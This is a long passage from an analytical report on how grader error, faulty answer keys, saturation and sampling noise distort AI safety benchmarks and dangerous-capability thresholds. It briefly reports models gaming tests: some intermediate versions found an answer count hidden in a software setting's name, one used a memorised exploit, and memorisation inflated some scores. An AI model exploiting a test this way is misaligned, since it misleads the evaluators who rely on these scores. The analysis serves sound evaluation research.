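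In the third study, the grader missed more than half of the harmful cases, but its verdicts still matched the human labels in 93.8% of decisions because harm was rare. The grader flagged 6.1% of all decisions as harmful, while people flagged 2.9%. A program that called every decision harmless would have matched the human labels 97.1% of the time.

Other recent measurements of grader agreement vary widely, partly because of how researchers chose the responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found a kappa of 0.86 between its grader and one human annotator on whether 185 responses complied unsafely. Its two model graders had a kappa of 0.65 with each other on whether a response was a refusal. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 clear-cut responses (78%), and Llama Guard, a moderation model,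 matched it on 102. That sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic graders disagreed, so the figures are probably lower than they would be on typical responses. Another 108 responses were too ambiguous or partial for a yes-or-no label.

The most pessimistic figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels and found that four widely used graders did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful. The sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any grader gets right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases rather than a whole test. The design also can't measure how many harmful responses that other grader missed. The paper corrects reported harm rates by multiplying them by the share of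 flags that people confirmed, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back the missed cases.

Agreement among several model graders doesn't show that their grades are correct. On some kinds of request in that study, the graders were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found model graders less consistent on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence, but it had no human labels to compare their grades with.

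### When error rates depend on the model being graded

Using a single correction for every model assumes the grader is equally reliable on all of them. Suppose two models never respond harmfully, but one refuses briefly while the other refuses and then explains the danger, like the responses behind the false alarms in *SARSteer*. If specificity is 98% on the first model and 96% on the second, their reported rates of harmful responses are 2% and 4%. Correcting both with the first model's specificity gives 0% and 2.3%, which slightly widens the gap between two models whose true rates are both 0%.

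There is good evidence that a grader's error rates differ between the models it grades. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down its grader's two error rates by model, using 600 human-labelled responses, but calls the breakdown preliminary.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the resulting error on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the true scores are known. When Mistral Large graded the biology answers, Youden's *J* was 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

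| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this falsely significant result, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. In mathematics, the grader's *J* didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still made the estimate worse than the raw grades did. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction, especially when two models are nearly tied.

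A grader that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their order, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves for a simple case. Suppose a grader marks 100 two-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The grader marks the models' additional correct answers wrong and their wrong answers correct, because the wrong answers match its own. A therefore scores 95% and B scores 85%, although A's true score is 85% and B's is 95%.

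### Combining human and model grades

Instead of measuring sensitivity and specificity, researchers can use a small human-graded sample to estimate the grader's net error on the model in question and subtract it. This is *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = model-graded rate on the large set + (human-graded rate − model-graded rate on the small sample)

Suppose the grader flags 2.9% of 20,000 responses as harmful. People grade another 1,000, chosen at random, and find 12 harmful, while the grader flags 33 of the same 1,000. The corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 2.9% + (1.2% − 3.3%), or 0.8%.

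When the grader is noisy, this can be less precise than the human grades alone. A later version, PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes along with the original, therefore chooses how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = human-graded rate + λ × (model-graded rate on the large set − model-graded rate on the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human grades. In the example, the best weight is about 0.3, which gives 1.2% − 0.3 × 0.4%, or about 1.1%. As the grader gets worse, the best weight falls towards zero, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a smaller and smaller number.

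The next table compares the methods for the grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, when the true harm rate is 1% and there are 1,000 randomly chosen human-graded responses and unlimited model grades.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0.31 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.45 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.27 points |

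The Rogan–Gladen correction is worse here than using the human grades alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, it would be better only if the true rate were between about 3% and 88%. They also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grades alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen.

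Rogan–Gladen lets a team reuse the measured error rates when the share of harmful responses changes, as long as the grader still misgrades each kind of response at the same rate, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample of human grades for each model. Prediction-powered inference also doesn't make up for a very poor grader. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval that excluded the true value.

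### How much human labelling a model can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed. If ρ is the correlation between the human and model grades, unlimited model grades can increase the effective size of the human sample by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In the safety example ρ² is 0.27, so 1,000 human grades combined with model grades can be at most as precise as about 1,380 human grades alone.

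They also show that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, the factor can't exceed two. This limit applies to the safety example, because the model behaves safely 99% of the time and the grader agrees with people on only 97.9% of responses. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four. Better specificity helps a lot when harm is rare. Raising it from 98% to 99.9% in the example would increase the factor from 1.38 to 5.2.

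In the experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, the factor stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Both the grading models and the models they grade have improved since 2024, but the limit depends on the difference between them. The savings can be larger where checking a response is much easier than producing it.

The limit assumes that people grade a random sample, so teams can sometimes do better by grading every flagged response and a random sample of the rest, as in an audit of answer keys. Of 10,000 responses from the model in the safety example, the grader flags about 288, of which about 90 are actually harmful. If people find no harmful responses in a random 500 of the 9,712 unflagged ones, there are probably no more than 58 in all 9,712, and the harm rate in the set is between 0.9% and 1.5%. This takes 788 human grades,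 and the lower figure doesn't depend on the grader's specificity.

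## Reading scores against dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as knowledge of biological weapons or skill at hacking. The results help them decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Their safety policies define dangerous capabilities in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Nobody can test either ability directly, so developers set thresholds on tests of related skills.

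If a model scores below the rule-out threshold, the developer treats it as lacking the dangerous capability. If it scores above the *signalling threshold*, the developer treats it as possibly having the capability, and investigates further or adds safeguards. The two thresholds can be the same number, but then a one-point difference in score can reverse the conclusion. If they differ, scores between them are inconclusive.

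Wrong answer keys and overly strict graders usually lower scores, so a capable model can fall below a rule-out threshold and look safe. They matter less when a model crosses a signalling threshold, because it did so despite them. Memorised answers and lenient graders are the main causes of false signals, which usually lead to safeguards that the model didn't need.

Some thresholds limit how often a model may behave badly. xAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If the grader mistakes 5% of refusals for answers, a model that always refuses has an expected measured rate at the limit. If the grader misses half of the real answers, a model that answers 9% of the questions would probably pass.

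### A rule-out with faulty keys

Suppose a developer has 100 open-ended questions and a rule-out threshold of 60%. A new model scores 56%, so the developer concludes that it lacks the capability. But if ten of the answer keys are wrong and the model got no credit on those questions, it answered 56 of the 90 questions with correct keys correctly, or 62%.

Sampling error further weakens the conclusion. The table uses Wilson's formula for the 95% interval and assumes the threshold is meant to apply to accuracy on sound questions.

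| Wrong keys | Accuracy on sound questions | Upper end of the interval | Highest score that supports a rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0% | 65.3% | 50 |
| 5 | 58.9% | 68.3% | 47 |
| 10 | 62.2% | 71.5% | 44 |
| 15 | 65.9% | 75.1% | 42 |

A cautious developer should compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, because clearing a capable model is the worse mistake. If an audit finds that between 5 and 15 keys are wrong, the upper end is 75.1%. Even with perfect keys, a score of 56% would be too high to rule out the capability. The lower end matters only for showing that the model definitely has the capability.

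Wrong answer keys also make the developer more likely to clear a model by mistake. A model with a true accuracy of 65% has about a one in eight chance of scoring below 60% when all the keys are right. With ten wrong keys, the chance is nearly three in five.

Ten wrong answer keys put the ceiling at 90%, so even a perfect system would score below a 92% threshold and pass the safety check. The developer might not notice, since every model would pass.

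### Thresholds set by human scores

Many developers use human experts' score on the same questions as the threshold instead of choosing an absolute number. Faulty answer keys then lower both the experts' score and the model's, and the effects can cancel out. If 10 of 100 keys are wrong, and the experts and the model each answer 40% of the other 90 questions correctly, both score 36%, so the comparison correctly shows them as equal.

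This fails if the experts share the key author's mistakes, which is plausible when they trained in the same field. Suppose they give the recorded answer on six of the ten questions with wrong keys, raising their score from 36% to 42%. A model that answers 45% of the sound questions correctly and doesn't share the mistakes scores 40.5%, which is below the experts' score although the model knows more. Memorisation has the opposite effect. A model that answers only 35% of the sound questions correctly but has memorised the ten wrong keys scores 41.5%, above the experts' original 36%.

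Refusals lower a model's score but not the threshold it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a test about mistakes in laboratory procedures, and 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. Both scores are above the 36.4% threshold, but if the results were closer to it, the adjustment could determine whether the model exceeded it. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse.

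The 36.4% threshold is also uncertain because it is the 80th percentile of scores from just 12 people with PhDs. The range from roughly the middle score to the highest has only about a 91% chance of containing the true 80th percentile for such experts.

### Biology and chemistry tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon's model scored 84% on the 1,273 biology questions and 66% on the 408 chemistry questions. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies built the test and filtered out sensitive information before release, which protects the public but doesn't establish that the answer keys are right. MMLU's faulty virology questions are a reason to check them. If the biology questions had MMLU's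 overall fault rate of 6.5%, and all the faults were wrong keys, a score of 84% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 90%.

In ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench set of biology research tasks, models must find and correct errors that the builders introduced into published laboratory protocols. The builders have a good basis for an answer key because they know which error they introduced. The key can still be incomplete if the published protocol had another fault or if more than one correction would work. On a multiple-choice version, Amazon's Nova Premier scored 48% and its earlier Nova Pro scored 34%.

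The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. It has 279 questions about practical laboratory work, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On the text-only questions, they averaged 21.1%.

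Such low scores from experts make the keys difficult to verify. In a blind audit, an expert's disagreement with the key is evidence of a fault, but here experts disagree with it most of the time. The questions may depend on experience that few people have, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam argued about some of theirs, or some keys may be wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra after excluding questions the model refused, and Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Claude Mythos 5. The maximum score is therefore at least 59%, though some of those points may not have come from correct answers.

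Small changes in how a developer runs the test can matter as much as a few wrong answers in the key. When Anthropic updated its VCT software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and both models score well above its signalling threshold of 22.1% either way. But with a rule-out threshold of 57%, the update would have reversed the conclusion for both models.

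### Cybersecurity tests

Cybersecurity tests can often check an attack by running it, but some tasks may still be impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and adjusted two for estimated ceilings.

One is CyberGym, in which a model must use a description of a known software flaw to crash a program. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in the repaired version. Epoch AI found that the descriptions were too vague in about 5% of the 1,507 cases and set the ceiling at 95%. It suspects the real ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the described flaw rather than another one.

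The other, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws, and the model must use each one to run code of its choice. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this in the default setting. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws. With that ceiling, a model that exploited every usable flaw would still score below a rule-out threshold of 70% and be cleared, and a model that scored 50% would have succeeded on 77% of the possible tasks. The exact ceiling hardly affected Epoch AI's comparison of models, as long as it was at least 50%, but it would matter much more for a fixed threshold.

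According to Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses two kinds of cybersecurity test. In one, models must break into target systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text, at four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In the other, an agent must carry out a long attack across a simulated network, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A complete run shows that the task can be finished in the test environment. Until a model completes one, a low score could come from a fault in the environment rather than a lack of ability.

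OpenAI found faults that affected scores in opposite directions. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 known flaws in web browser components, and its public grader couldn't reliably tell whether a model had triggered the intended one, which OpenAI says led to an "error ceiling". OpenAI added a second agent to investigate the cause of each crash and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting, but OpenAI thinks memorisation may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

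### How developers choose the numbers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. To judge whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tests based on laboratory data and set what it calls an indicative threshold for each. It surveyed 14 outside experts to set three of the thresholds and used other expert guidance for the fourth. The table gives the better result where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra.

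| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Prediction loss (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

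OpenAI describes most of these thresholds as difficult to set and expects to change them. It does not give the reliability of the laboratory measurements that serve as the answer keys, which would vary if someone repeated the experiments. The noise ceiling for R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, equals this reliability, whereas the ceiling for a correlation is its square root. A model therefore cannot reach the threshold of 0.60 on the human protein test unless at least 60% of the variation in the measurements is real rather than noise.

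On the first test, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529. Both models may lack the same ability, or both may be near the noise ceiling. A ceiling of 0.53 would require a reliability of only 0.28, which seems low for a useful dataset, but repeated measurements could show whether the reliability is that low. If it were, no future model could reach the 0.600 threshold by predicting correctly.

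The evolution test has a different limit, because mutations are partly random. OpenAI based its threshold partly on a simple prediction method that uses mutations from other runs of the experiment. The model appears to be given only the earlier results of the run it is predicting, so some of the gap between Astra's loss and the threshold may come from this missing information.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem on one of its CB-2 tests by comparing models with people. In that test, 57 participants and the models analyse the same RNA data, predict the results for new sequences and design sequences of their own. Noise in the measurements lowers everyone's prediction scores. The test has two signalling thresholds, the 75th percentile of the participants and the top participant's score. Mythos 5.1 beat the first threshold on both prediction and design.

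The comparison with people still depends on equal conditions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision, estimates that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. If a larger budget would have improved the model's score, the test understates its ability, and comparing it with the participants doesn't correct for that.

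Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels for severe risks and adds tracked capability levels for some risks. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against each level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It treats fixed question sets as "additional static evaluations" and includes outside testing.

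Developers sometimes describe scoring faults without estimating their size. Anthropic warns that its grader for a test of DNA-order screening may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten targets, while the lower of two concern levels requires all ten. Anthropic publishes an interval that covers variation between trials but not grading errors. It plans to drop the test, partly because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work.

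### What happens when a test saturates

A saturated test can no longer rule out a capability, because models already score above the threshold. This has happened to most public multiple-choice tests for biological risk. Epoch AI found that models' scores had risen from mostly below those of experts in early 2023 to clearly above them. It also found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, while VCT was not.

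The cautious response is to assume that the model has the capability. Anthropic did this when, as scores rose, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI likewise activated its safeguards for High biological capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments, and then classified Astra as Critical.

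If developers add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a capability, errors in a saturated test matter less at that capability level, but the next level needs harder tests. OpenAI has retired two saturated cybersecurity tests and is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench, which it believes may be approaching saturation. Astra's score there is only 63.5% after the refusal adjustment, so OpenAI may suspect that much of the remaining 36.5% is unattainable. An audit of the failed questions could show whether that is true.

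Two other tests that OpenAI retired show how a low score can mislead. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, and the threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%. If a correct pick earns the point, choosing one candidate at random would score 20% on average, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the result. OpenAI hadn't told the model that only one candidate was correct, so it may have chosen several or none. Some intermediate versions of the model found the number of correct candidates in the name of a software setting, which was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

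The other test used another AI model's predictions, instead of laboratory results, to score DNA designs. Astra scored 11%, and the threshold was 90%. OpenAI was concerned that future models might improve their scores by reproducing the scoring model's mistakes, so a model could cross the threshold without designing DNA that works.

Anthropic's automated AI research tasks also no longer play a significant part in its decisions, because recent models have passed the best human scores on many of them. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy began putting less weight on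 yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments in February 2026.

Outside evaluators also have too few hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

### What regulators and guidance ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers how developers assess and reduce severe risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that follow the code, has sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable tests and rigorous testing. An audit of the answer keys would fit under the last two. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also applies to developers' risk assessments, and Anthropic uses one compliance framework for the code and the act.

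*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that governance thresholds should account for weaknesses in the tests. Training data that resembles the questions can inflate scores, and good written answers may not predict success in a laboratory. Some tests also allow shortcuts, such as classifying genetic sequences by their length or composition without understanding what they do. A correct answer key doesn't solve these problems, so a developer can know a test's exact ceiling and still not know what a high score means for real risk.

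### Whether one test's ceiling matters

Developers can reply that no single score decides whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 supports this. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a signalling threshold of 0.80, and it also crossed the VCT threshold and the first threshold on the RNA test. Anthropic still concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2, because experts who worked with it found that it produced few new ideas, had poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented the literature and gave overconfident estimates. A few wrong answer keys would not have changed that conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on the same kind of evidence, since that model still had several of these weaknesses.

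METR (2026) also drew on many sources when it assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. These included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, earlier trends and a few tests of its own. One faulty benchmark among 212 would hardly affect the result.

But using many tests helps only if their errors differ. If every score is three points too low, so is the average of all 212. Wrong keys and strict graders tend to push scores down, while contamination and lenient graders push them up, and we have no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. After finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can "give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

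Expert judgment has similar problems. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no outside organisation checked it. With so few raters, one different opinion could change the overall result more than dozens of errors in a large test's answer key.

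A low rating from experts also needs a point of comparison. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a biology exercise with the later Mythos 5.2, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model is far from replacing world-leading specialists if the same graders would give the specialists' plan a 9, but the gap is small if they would give it a 4. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what higher result would have changed the decision.

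The reply is strongest when a model is already well above a signalling threshold or has the relevant safeguards, and weakest when a developer uses several low scores to rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with its four biology tests. The developer could check whether its conclusion still holds when every score is replaced with the highest value that its ceiling and sampling error allow. If it doesn't, the developer should first audit the answer keys of the tests responsible.
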